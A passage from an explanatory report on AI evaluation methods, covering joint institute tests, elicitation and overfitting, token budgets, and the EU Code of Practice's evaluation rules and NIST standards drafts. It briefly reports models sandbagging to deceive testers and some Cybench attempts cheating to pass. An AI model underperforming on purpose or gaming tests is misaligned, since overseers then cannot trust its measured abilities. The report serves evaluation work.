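Faults in the test environment also lowered the agents' scores. In one Intercode task, the agents were told to open a file named "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error. In another, the agents couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The search was crude and most of the tasks remained solvable, but the faults may have made Model F look weaker relative to Model E than it was.

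These exercises showed that testers can't tell in advance which settings will affect scores. Output parsing changed one score by 6 points, while removing a tool hardly changed another. Reporting rules that cover only a short list of "important" settings would therefore miss some that matter, so evaluators need to record all of them.

The later exercises also provide less evidence of agreement between institutes than the first one did. When one institute runs all the tests, or several share a setup, the results are consistent but don't show how much they would have differed if each institute had worked alone. The clearest figures on that still come from the 2024 pilot, which used one model and two easy tests. A useful fourth exercise would have several institutes independently test the same current model, sharing only the Network's guide, and then compare scores.

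### Who can run the tests

An exercise like that requires institutes that can run the models themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses published records to classify each member's role in the three joint tests. It separates authority over a test's design from authority over the resources the test needs, such as computing power, model access and funding.

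The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, annotated Kiswahili answers in the second exercise. In the third, it also wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools and helped analyse the cybersecurity results, and its staff are co-authors of the report. But there is no record of Kenya running a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

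Dividing the work this way is efficient, and having a single operator avoids the parsing problems of the pilot. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records don't show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests. But an institute that only supplies tasks or annotations has to trust someone else's harness and settings, and can't check a surprising score by rerunning the test. Adan and colleagues want members to have a say over methods, priorities and publication as well as access. For comparability alone, members probably need computing power and engineers more urgently, because ten institutes can't confirm each other's results if only a few of them can produce any.

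### Drawing out ability, step by step

The Network released its guide in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the Network's first best-practice document. The guide is voluntary. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test other people's models, and assumes they use existing benchmarks. It builds on NIST AI 800-2 but gives more specific advice on elicitation.

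The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to aim for the level of elicitation that suits their purpose, which is not always the one that produces the highest possible score. Evaluators find this level by experiment, and the main danger is overfitting.

Suppose an outside evaluator has a benchmark of 200 chemistry questions. Following the guide, the work could go like this:

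1. Divide the questions into three sets that don't overlap, and write down how. The evaluator might use 4 questions for exploration (the guide suggests 2 to 5), 146 for tuning (70–80% of the total) and 50 for the final score (20–30%).
2. Run the 4 exploration questions and read every answer. Perhaps the model writes an essay where the scoring software expects a number, or refuses a harmless question about solvents.
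3. Change the prompt or a setting, such as the reasoning effort, and run the tuning questions. Record what changed, why, and what happened to the score. Repeat, and keep the records of versions that made things worse.
4. Choose the final setup and stop changing it.
5. Run the 50 final questions, which nobody has looked at during tuning, and report that score.

Suppose the evaluator skips the division, tries 20 prompts on the 50 final questions and reports the best result. Suppose also that all 20 prompts are equally good, and that with any of them the model would answer 70% of such questions correctly. The scores will still vary by chance, say with a standard deviation of 4 points from prompt to prompt. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the guide.) The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the evaluator would typically report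 about 77.5% for a model whose true rate is 70%.

Tuning and scoring on all 200 questions would shrink this error to a little under 4 points. With separate sets, the winning prompt's score on the 146 tuning questions is also about 4 points too high, but its score on the 50 fresh questions averages 70%. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't reveal the error, because its formula assumes the evaluator tried only one prompt.

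An evaluator can also easily spoil the final set later. If the evaluator adjusts the prompt after a disappointing final score and runs the 50 questions again, those questions have become tuning questions.

The guide's proportions make scores imprecise on a benchmark this small. With one attempt at each question, a score of 70% on 50 questions has a 95% margin of about 13 points, compared with about 6 on all 200. The guide says in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets matters more. An evaluator with only a few prompts to compare might do better to reverse the proportions, since tuning on 50 questions and scoring on 146 would cut the margin to about 7 points.

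The suggested exploration set of 4 questions is also too small for one of the checks the guide recommends. A company that hosts a model may serve a degraded copy, for instance one with its weights compressed to save memory. The guide suggests checking for this by comparing results on the exploration set with the developer's published scores. But an undegraded model with a true accuracy of 70% would get two or fewer of the 4 questions right about a third of the time. The tuning set is better for this check.

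For more detail, the guide refers readers to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which has a longer list of techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, and report failed experiments as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

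UK AISI also relates elicitation to the people it worries about, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. The Network's guide leaves open when to stop eliciting, but UK AISI's approach suggests stopping when the effort matches what the person or group of concern could manage. A week of engineering on a multi-agent system will overstate the threat from a lone fraudster with an ordinary subscription, but is probably too little to reflect what a foreign intelligence service could do.

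Preregistration, in which evaluators document their plan and have it approved before they begin, would also help with overfitting. The pilot teams discussed it in 2024, and the guide's glossary lists it as best practice, but none of the guide's steps includes it.

### How many tokens to allow

In the third joint test, doubling Model E's token limit made almost no difference to its performance on Cybench. The model reached its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself without making progress.

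That finding did not hold for newer models. In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests models on security tasks, published experiments with much larger token budgets. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so further gains on hard tasks quickly become expensive. A single attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but the total cost is higher because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and repeated attempts.

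Irregular proposes choosing the budget per attempt that gives the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $4 each produce one success, ten at $10 produce four, and ten at $20 produce five. The costs per success are $40, $25 and $40, so the evaluator would choose the $10 budget. This method is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but less suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability, because the $20 budget produced one more success than the $10 budget and a rich attacker would pay for it.

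A later study, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, found the same pattern in other fields. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two programming benchmarks by about 25%. Exceptions included HealthBench, a set of medical tasks on which every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

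Token budgets also change how fast AI seems to be improving. UK AISI estimated that the leading models complete cyber tasks roughly 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks 14 hours long at the same rate with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

UK AISI had nevertheless kept the cap at 2.5 million in an earlier analysis of the trend. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* gives two reasons. The cap kept results comparable, and without it the models succeeded so often that UK AISI couldn't calculate how long a task they could handle. The longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is presumably an extrapolation and deserves some caution.

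The obvious remedy is to publish the success rate at several token budgets, so that results at small budgets can be compared with those of older models and results at large budgets show what the newest models can do. This need not require any runs beyond those at the largest budget. For the third joint test, Seah and colleagues counted a finished attempt as a success at a smaller budget only if the agent had succeeded within that many tokens. One set of long runs can therefore give the success rate at every smaller budget, although an agent that knew it had fewer tokens might have worked differently.

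UK AISI now tests models at multiple token budgets and wants other evaluators to report curves showing how results change with budget. The Network's guide, published the same summer, mentions token budgets only briefly and refers readers to UK AISI for details.

### The same grading, different prompts

The guide requires models to be graded identically when their results are compared. It allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability.

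A developer whose model comes second can complain that the evaluator worked harder on the winner. If the US team in the pilot had tested one model on SQuAD2.0 and the UK team had tested another, a model up to 9 points weaker could have tied with the stronger one, even with both teams following the guide's rule.

Even when every model gets identical prompts and settings, the setup that testers choose will suit some models better than others. On Intercode, Model E's average score was 39% lower at a temperature of 1.15 than at 0.55, while Model F was much less sensitive to temperature. Testing both models at 1.15 would therefore put Model E at a disadvantage.

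Evaluators could make comparisons fairer by allowing each model the same number of prompt versions, staff time and token budget. The guide asks only for a record of what they tried. Using separate final questions already removes one unfair advantage, the 7.5 points that 20 tries can gain by luck in the example above. It doesn't remove the real gain from a better prompt, and staff who have worked with one company's models for years will find a better prompt for those models faster.

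How much weight the complaint deserves depends on what the score is for. An official who asks whether a model can carry out a cyberattack needs to know what the model can do, and it would make no sense to test it less thoroughly because a rival model got less attention. The complaint is justified when the score is used to rank models or decide which to buy. In those cases, the evaluator should publish a score from a common setup next to the tuned score, along with the number of setups tried for each model. ARC Prize does something similar by publishing results from two harnesses. The guide allows this but would be stronger if it recommended it.

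The firm rule is also less simple than it sounds, because the same grader can treat two models differently. In the GSM8K test, grading relied partly on software that extracted the answers, and a program written for one format penalises a model that tends to use another. Judge models can be unfair in subtler ways. Suppose two models each give unacceptable answers to 20% of prompts, but the first always starts with a warning and the second never does. If the judge misses half of the bad answers that begin with a warning and makes no other mistakes, it will pass 90% of the first model's answers and 80% of the second's. In the third joint test, judge models were more lenient than people were in most languages, but stricter in Mandarin.

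The guide tells evaluators to check a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. If they are comparing models, the sample should include enough answers from each model and in each language to reveal errors that favour one model.

### What the guide leaves out

The guide covers automated tests, mostly of capability. It excludes tests of safeguards, propensity tests, uplift studies and assessments that need a subject expert. It also doesn't explain how to build a new benchmark or interpret a result. For example, it doesn't help an evaluator decide whether a score of 70% on a chemistry test is worrying.

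The guide's largest gap is in its coverage of agents. Many of its practices apply to them, but it leaves harness design and isolating the test environment to other documents. Yet the Network's most recent joint test was about agents, and the strongest evidence that token budgets matter also concerns agents. Members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

Some gaps reflect disagreement or uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists what members had and hadn't settled in San Diego. They agreed that evaluators should describe the elicitation for each test separately, but had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be. They also hadn't settled on a method for testing a whole product rather than only the model inside it.

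The guide lists two open questions for evaluators with little money: whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and which of its many recommendations to follow first. Suppose an evaluator has 78 cyber tasks, the number in one of UK AISI's analyses, and each attempt costs $10. Trying 20 setups once each on 58 tuning tasks takes 1,160 attempts and costs $11,600, while the final test, with ten attempts at each of the other 20 tasks, costs only $2,000. Tuning makes the score informative, but because it costs so much more, it is the step a small organisation will be most tempted to skip.

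France's evaluation institute, INESIA, addressed the question in an article that accompanied the guide. INESIA advises evaluators to ask first which decision the result will inform and what result would change it, then to start with light tests and test more thoroughly only if those show something. In the example, the evaluator could try three setups at a small token budget before using more tokens. If the model already solves enough tasks to worry the client, further tuning may be unnecessary. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may be weak or may have needed a better prompt or more tokens. An evaluator who stops there should report the score as a lower bound, along with the number of setups and the budget.

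## The EU Code of Practice: criteria with legal consequences

An evaluator can ignore the Network's guide or a NIST guideline without penalty. In the EU, developers of the most capable AI models have a legal duty to evaluate them, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet that duty. Its safety and security chapter contains the rules on evaluation and covers only models "with systemic risk", which are about as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm in the EU.

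### Who wrote the Code

The European Commission says its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, called for participants to help draft the code on 30 July 2024. The office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and governance, and their nine leaders wrote the safety and security chapter. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chaired one of these three groups. Anka Reuel, one of the two Stanford researchers who later found little documentation for OpenAI's hallucination test, was a vice-chair of another.

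The European Commission reported at the opening meeting that a public consultation had drawn almost 430 submissions. About 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of EU member states and international observers, then took part in the working groups and workshops. After the first draft came out in November 2024, participants could question the chairs online, answer polls and send written comments. The Commission counted 354 written submissions on that draft. A second draft followed that winter and a third on 11 March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the 1 May deadline mentioned in the first draft.

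Model developers also had their own workshops, where they could talk directly to the chairs and vice-chairs during the four drafting rounds. The European Commission said this was because the Code is mainly addressed to developers. The Commission lists one of these workshops, along with the public consultation, as a basis for the first draft.

### How the requirements changed

Few of the standardised protocols that the AI Act calls for existed in 2024, so the chairs had to describe good testing without them. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) set general duties and asked participants to help with the details, including what scientific rigour should mean in practice. The final safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more specific on most points.

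| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | "Best-in-class", to draw out the model's abilities fully | At least state of the art, and at least equal to what likely misusers could manage |
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts, such as the AI Office and other third parties | Testing by independent external evaluators, with two exemptions |
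| Time for evaluators | Enough for rigorous work | Enough for competent work; for most evaluations, at least 20 business days is appropriate |
| Access for evaluators | Enough model access and computing power | Where appropriate, also the model's private reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Reporting to the AI Office | Enough detail for others to assess the methods | All relevant results, how the developer obtained them, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |
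| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Four, without discrimination |

In between, the chairs tried percentage targets. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* called these key performance indicators. For the most severe risks, developers were to put about as much effort into elicitation as into their leading research projects outside safety, with a target of 75% of the engineering hours spent on the largest such project. Other targets were for 75% of the evaluations in a report to have high internal and external validity, for half of those on the highest risks to have been reproduced, and for all evaluations to include a statement of uncertainty.

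Targets like these are easy to check, but a developer can meet them without properly testing for a serious risk. A developer with eight evaluations could reach 75% validity even if the two unsound ones were its only tests of knowledge about biological weapons. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all the targets and "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead. The chairs told participants not to expect the targets to return.

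The final text dropped some useful requirements along with the numbers. It no longer compares elicitation with the effort a company puts into its leading research projects outside safety, which was the only test of whether a safety team had serious resources by the company's own standards. The second draft had a separate commitment to report the uncertainty of results. In the final text, statistical significance is only one example of how a developer might show internal validity, and the required contents of a report do not include error margins. A developer could therefore send the AI Office a score with no confidence interval and argue that it had shown validity in other ways.

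The chairs also changed the definition of "state of the art". In the second draft, it meant methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators. In the final text, "best practice" is what developers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art is whatever goes beyond that. This standard is demanding if the AI Office takes it literally, but it is harder to apply than the earlier one because no group's opinion now settles what qualifies.

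The final text still requires developers to consider discrimination when they look for further systemic risks, but they have to assess it only if they conclude that it is such a risk. The first draft did not leave that conclusion to them.

### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter contains the core evaluation rules. It applies to the full assessment that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market, but not to simpler automated tests during development. For example, a developer might build a practice network to test whether its model can break into a company's computer network. Signatories must conduct the full evaluations "with high scientific and technical rigour", ensuring internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

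- **Internal validity** means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test and free of methodological flaws. If the model crashes a server and the scoring software counts this as a break-in, as happened in CAISI's tests, the success rate is wrong even for the practice network. Detailed inspection of transcripts, large enough samples and measures to keep test data out of training all help to show internal validity.
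- **External validity** means that the result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A practice network with no security staff watching for intruders may be much easier to attack than a bank's. The developer would need to document this difference and preferably test on several kinds of network.
- **Reproducibility** means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. If a second team runs the attack test with the same tools and token limit and gets a success rate of 20% instead of 60%, the first result needs explaining.

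A developer can show reproducibility by releasing the test materials securely to the AI Office rather than publishing them. This avoids contamination and keeps attack methods away from criminals, but it means a result can count as reproducible even if no outside researcher has had the chance to repeat it. The second draft had a fourth criterion, portability, which would have made it easier for others to run a test on different models. All that remains of it is a suggestion that developers use public interfaces, standards and tools.

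The Code sets stricter requirements for elicitation than the Network's guide. Developers must use techniques that reduce the risk of underestimating the model and the risk that the model deceives the tester, for example by "sandbagging" (performing badly on purpose). The Code lists extra computing power during the test, better tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning (further training of the model). Elicitation must at least match what the misusers in the developer's own risk scenario could do, and the setup must at least match how people will probably use the model.

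The second minimum would have affected the argument over ARC-AGI-3 if that test had concerned a systemic risk. A developer whose products carry over private reasoning, as OpenAI's do, could hardly satisfy the Code using only a harness that discards that reasoning, although the developer could also publish that score. The first minimum depends on the scenario, which developers write themselves. A developer that imagines a lone amateur has much less work to do than one that imagines a criminal group with hired engineers.

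Evaluation teams must have relevant expertise, enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. The Code gives 20 business days only as an example of adequate testing time, but a developer that gives its testers one week would need a good reason. External evaluators are also entitled to adequate time, access and resources.

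### When a comparison exempts a model

A developer can skip external evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through the process or was on the market before the Code. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. Another is that the developer knows of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

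Under this rule, whether two results are comparable has legal consequences. On a small benchmark, a stronger model can score no higher than a weaker one by luck. Suppose the new model is truly 4 points better at the kind of task in the test, and the developer gives each model one attempt at 200 tasks. With the same variances as in the payment-software example and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, the new model would tie or score lower about one time in seven. With two such benchmarks, this would happen on both about one time in fifty, so requiring that *all* scores be no higher protects against this kind of error. The Code also asks for a wide safety margin to allow for measurement errors.

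The developer still chooses which benchmarks are relevant and how to run them. The elicitation rules apply to these tests too, but a developer that spent months tuning prompts for the reference model and a day tuning them for the new one would make the new model look safer by comparison without obviously cheating. The Code would be stronger if it required equal effort on both models.

### What the AI Office and the public see

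Before a developer puts a model on the market, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes the tests, scoring and elicitation, and compares scores across model versions, across test settings and, where possible, with people's performance. The report's five random samples from an evaluation are enough to show what the tasks look like but far too few to reliably find rare cheating. About 0.3% of attempts in CAISI's Cybench logs involved successful cheating, and at that rate five random samples would include a case less than 2% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and will probably have to if it wants to check a surprising result.

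The report is due by the time the developer releases the model, though the AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer submits an interim version. The Code therefore doesn't require the regulator's approval before release. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if new tools or better test methods undermine the original assessment.

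The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Code does not prescribe common tests or a common harness, so two developers could both follow it and produce scores that can't be compared. The final text omits the first draft's request for results in an "easily comparable format".

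### Developers' access to the chairs

Civil society groups objected that the separate workshops gave developers privileged access. A claim that a test is unworkable may go unchallenged in a meeting of developers, whereas an independent evaluator could dispute it in a working group. The developers also had a financial interest in lighter rules.

The Commission's defence is that the Code places its duties on these companies. They also know things the chairs needed to learn, such as how long a test takes and which kinds of access would expose a model to theft. According to the European Commission (2025), the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations and downstream companies (those that build products on others' models) to workshops too with the third draft. By then the chairs had dropped the percentage targets.

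The final text seems to be only a partial victory for industry, since developers got rid of the targets but not of external evaluation, which their trade bodies had attacked. Civil society groups also complained about the result. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in three of the working groups and submitted comments to the AI Office, said the third draft's requirements moved further from transparency and fundamental rights. The drafts don't show whether the workshops caused any particular change, because the chairs also had hundreds of written submissions that may have made the same points.

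### Burden and immature methods

Some objections concerned the Code's legal basis. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the draft went beyond the Act and should prescribe outcomes more and methods less. Critics also had a good legal point about external testing, because a recital of the Act mentions internal or external testing "as appropriate", so the Act doesn't require outside testers in every case. techUK (2025), a British trade association, noted in its summary that the third draft called for outside testers. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, industry bodies called these outside assessments "burdensome".

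They also argued that evaluation science is young, that few organisations can test for systemic risks, and that a compulsory test with a poor method could be expensive and prove little. The final text addresses some of these concerns. A developer that makes an early, serious search and finds no qualified evaluator may proceed without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Smaller companies may write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for support. The Code refers to the state of the art instead of naming benchmarks, so developers do not have to keep using methods that stop working.

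This flexibility also creates uncertainty for developers. With a target of 75%, they would have known in advance whether they had done enough. Under the final wording, they have to judge what counts as state of the art, and the AI Office may disagree after the release. The less prescriptive rules that companies asked for also give the regulator more discretion.

### How independent is an external evaluator?

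During the last round of drafting, interface, a European think tank, proposed requiring outside assessment by default and exempting developers only after a four-week search for an assessor. It argued that a firm rule would give new evaluation organisations the confidence to enter the market. The final text is close to this proposal, but suggests a public call open for 20 business days (four weeks) only as an example of an adequate search.

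It also called for the AI Office to accredit assessors, but the Code did not adopt this. Each developer picks its own evaluator and explains the choice in the Model Report. Evaluators need expertise, sound information security and, where necessary, an agreement to keep commercial secrets. They must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and be free to reach their own conclusions.

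The Code doesn't specify how much paid work amounts to financial dependence. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from a developer is probably independent and one that earns 80% probably isn't, but most small evaluators will fall somewhere in between because the market has only a handful of customers. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be. Accreditation would not remove this incentive, but it would let the AI Office exclude evaluators that had been too lenient.

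Control over publication is a clearer test, and METR had only partial control when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The Code says evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A developer could therefore comply with this provision and still hold a contractual veto over some findings, although a veto over conclusions would be hard to reconcile with the Code's definition of independence.

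The rules for testing after release are stricter. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to the rules. These rules probably do more for independence than the definition does, because developers have to publish their criteria for choosing applicants and no fee is involved. But this testing happens too late to influence the original release.

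### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier copy of the Commission's list also included Accexible, and the page gives no reason for its absence now. The total has limited importance for frontier evaluation because the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

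Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter, Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. xAI told the press that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far. Google signed the Code but warned about unintended consequences of the Act, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

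Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers are not on the list of signatories either. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

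### The legal effect

Developers can sign the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and those that don't must show by other means that they comply with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi adds that they are likely to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

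Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Refusing to sign may not much change the standard a developer has to meet. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. If Meta tells the AI Office that it meets the Act in its own way, officials will very likely compare its testing with Appendix 3, because they have no other description as detailed.

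The duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Models on the market before the duties began have a longer transition period. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

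### The first requests for information

The AI Office used these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday.

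According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluation. This suggests that the AI Office sees external evaluation as something to check early. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

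Arab48's Arabic-language report on the AI Act's first enforcement test (2026) says instead that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. The report may have combined the two sets, because few companies make models that the safety chapter covers. It also points out that a request doesn't mean the Commission has found a violation. If the replies are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself.

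A request for information can show whether a developer hired an outside evaluator, how long the evaluator had and what access it got. It is harder to judge whether the elicitation was state of the art, and the AI Office will need technical advice to do so. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the Commission draws on the recommendations of a scientific panel of 60 experts and guides companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that aims to make companies apply the Code consistently. These two channels could turn phrases such as "adequate access" into working rules, though companies outside the taskforce would have less influence on those rules.

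The European Commission has started to publish detailed interpretations of the Code, but not yet of its evaluation criteria. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) analyses who inside a company should be responsible for managing risk and provides a checklist. The evaluation criteria in Appendix 3 need similar guidance more urgently, because a developer can name a responsible executive in a day but may spend months on a test that the AI Office then finds inadequate.

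Some of the material for such a checklist already exists. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) lists practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They range from test design to documentation, with separate advice for benchmarks and uplift studies. The Code also allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, and its first draft described the Code as an interim measure until the EU adopts formal standards for general-purpose models.

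## From a NIST draft to a formal standard

The international standards that signatories of the EU Code may rely on come from committees in which each member country has one vote. A new standard usually takes about three years. NIST is trying to shorten the process with its Zero Drafts project, which it announced in March 2025. NIST writes a preliminary standard with outside help and submits it to a private-sector standards organisation, which can change the text or reject it.

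### Why NIST writes the first text

According to NIST, the people it consulted about AI standards repeatedly said that they needed some standards urgently, and that those standards required expertise from many people who don't normally take part in standards work. Meeting both needs at once is difficult because a larger and more varied group usually takes longer to agree.

A zero draft gives a committee a complete text to amend from its first meeting, so it doesn't have to settle the scope and produce a text before it can argue about details. NIST will also have heard many of the likely objections by then, because anyone can email comments or host a "listening session" where a group gives its views to NIST staff. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, also lists the Consortium and a coordinating group for federal agencies as sources of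 input. Comments on zero drafts become part of the public record, whereas CAISI did not plan to publish those on AI 800-2.

People who comment on the draft lose their influence once NIST submits it, unless they join a national standards committee. For example, a university team might persuade NIST to include a clause on error margins, but the international committee could then delete it. NIST also gives up control, since it will not maintain the document after submission and expects to be one of many participants in the committees.

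Still, whoever writes the first complete text has an advantage, because amending a draft is easier than replacing it. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) quotes the US AI Action Plan's instruction that the government use standards bodies to promote American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Other countries may be wary of letting the US use its advantage this way, and could resist a draft even if it is technically sound.

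### The TEVV outline

NIST offered four topics and chose two for the pilot: documentation of datasets and models, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, released in July 2025, is a 17-page outline of the TEVV standard.

The proposed standard has five clauses. The first three cover scope, references to existing ISO documents, and definitions. Clause 4 explains how the concepts relate, what evaluations cannot establish, and what evaluators should document. Clause 5 concerns the organisation behind the test, including how it sets objectives and gives its assessors enough resources and independence. The first of two appendices will contain worked examples, and the second will list test methods.

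In the outline, "evaluation" is the umbrella term for judging a system against documented criteria. The other three terms are easier to tell apart with the benefits agency that wants an AI agent to repair its payment software:

- **Verification** checks whether the system meets its specification. The supplier might confirm that the agent never edits files outside the payment folder, as the contract demands.
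- **Validation** checks whether the system suits its intended use. The agency might find that the agent meets every line of the specification but writes repairs that its programmers can't maintain.
- **Testing** is one method of evaluation, with a strict and repeatable procedure. Running the agent on 200 old faults and counting the correct repairs is a test, while interviewing the programmers is not.

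Clause 4 also lists what a report should explain: what the evaluators could and couldn't measure; how accurate, general and uncertain the results are; which conditions affected them; and why the evaluators made their main choices. NIST wants more discussion of methods than other fields need, because AI systems are so complex.

NIST asked reviewers whether the structure was right, whether the definitions were consistent, and how the approach would fit with existing ISO guidance and practice in other industries. It also asked them to suggest sources and examples, and to point out anything that was wrong or "not ready for standardization".

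NIST put the specific methods in an appendix because they vary widely and some are immature. It considers methods for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, to be well established. Methods for other AI systems are changing quickly, especially those for testing a system where people use it. The appendix will therefore be an admittedly incomplete catalogue that lists each method's inputs, outputs, strengths and weaknesses, including any contamination problems. The standard will give evaluators a way to choose a method without requiring a particular one.

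TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, welcomed the decision not to prescribe methods. It wanted adversarial testing moved from the appendix into the main text, as a core step for high-risk systems. It also asked for a section on agents and for a library of mathematically defined metrics, so that buyers could compare results from different suppliers. Because organisations would choose their own metrics from the library, two suppliers' results would be comparable only where a buyer or regulator told both which metric to use.

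Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public models, objected that AI evaluation is broader than TEVV and includes exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The dispute is partly about words, since NIST already treats evaluation as the broadest of the four terms. But a standard with "testing" in its title could lead companies to neglect the slower impact studies.

Comments on the outline closed on 12 September 2025. In March 2026, NIST said it was drafting the full text, and in May it set up a task group in the Consortium for the TEVV draft. At the end of July, NIST's project page still listed only the outline, which was more than a year old. The project has not been quick so far, even though NIST doesn't yet need anyone else's vote.

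### Documentation cards

The documentation draft moved ahead of the TEVV draft. NIST took comments on its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) until October 2025 and released the full text in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes that text as the first document the pilot has released.

A documentation card is a form with set fields, somewhat like the label on a food packet. A separate card for TEVV, which NIST has asked the Consortium's documentation group to produce, does not seem to be public yet, but the model card in Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, already has a section on evaluation. These are the fields in its default version:

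| Evaluation field | What the developer enters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | The methods, and whether people, software or both carried them out | Recommended |
| Test datasets | A dataset card for each, or a description if the data are secret | Recommended |
| Third-party evaluation | Who did it, what they examined and what access they had | Optional |
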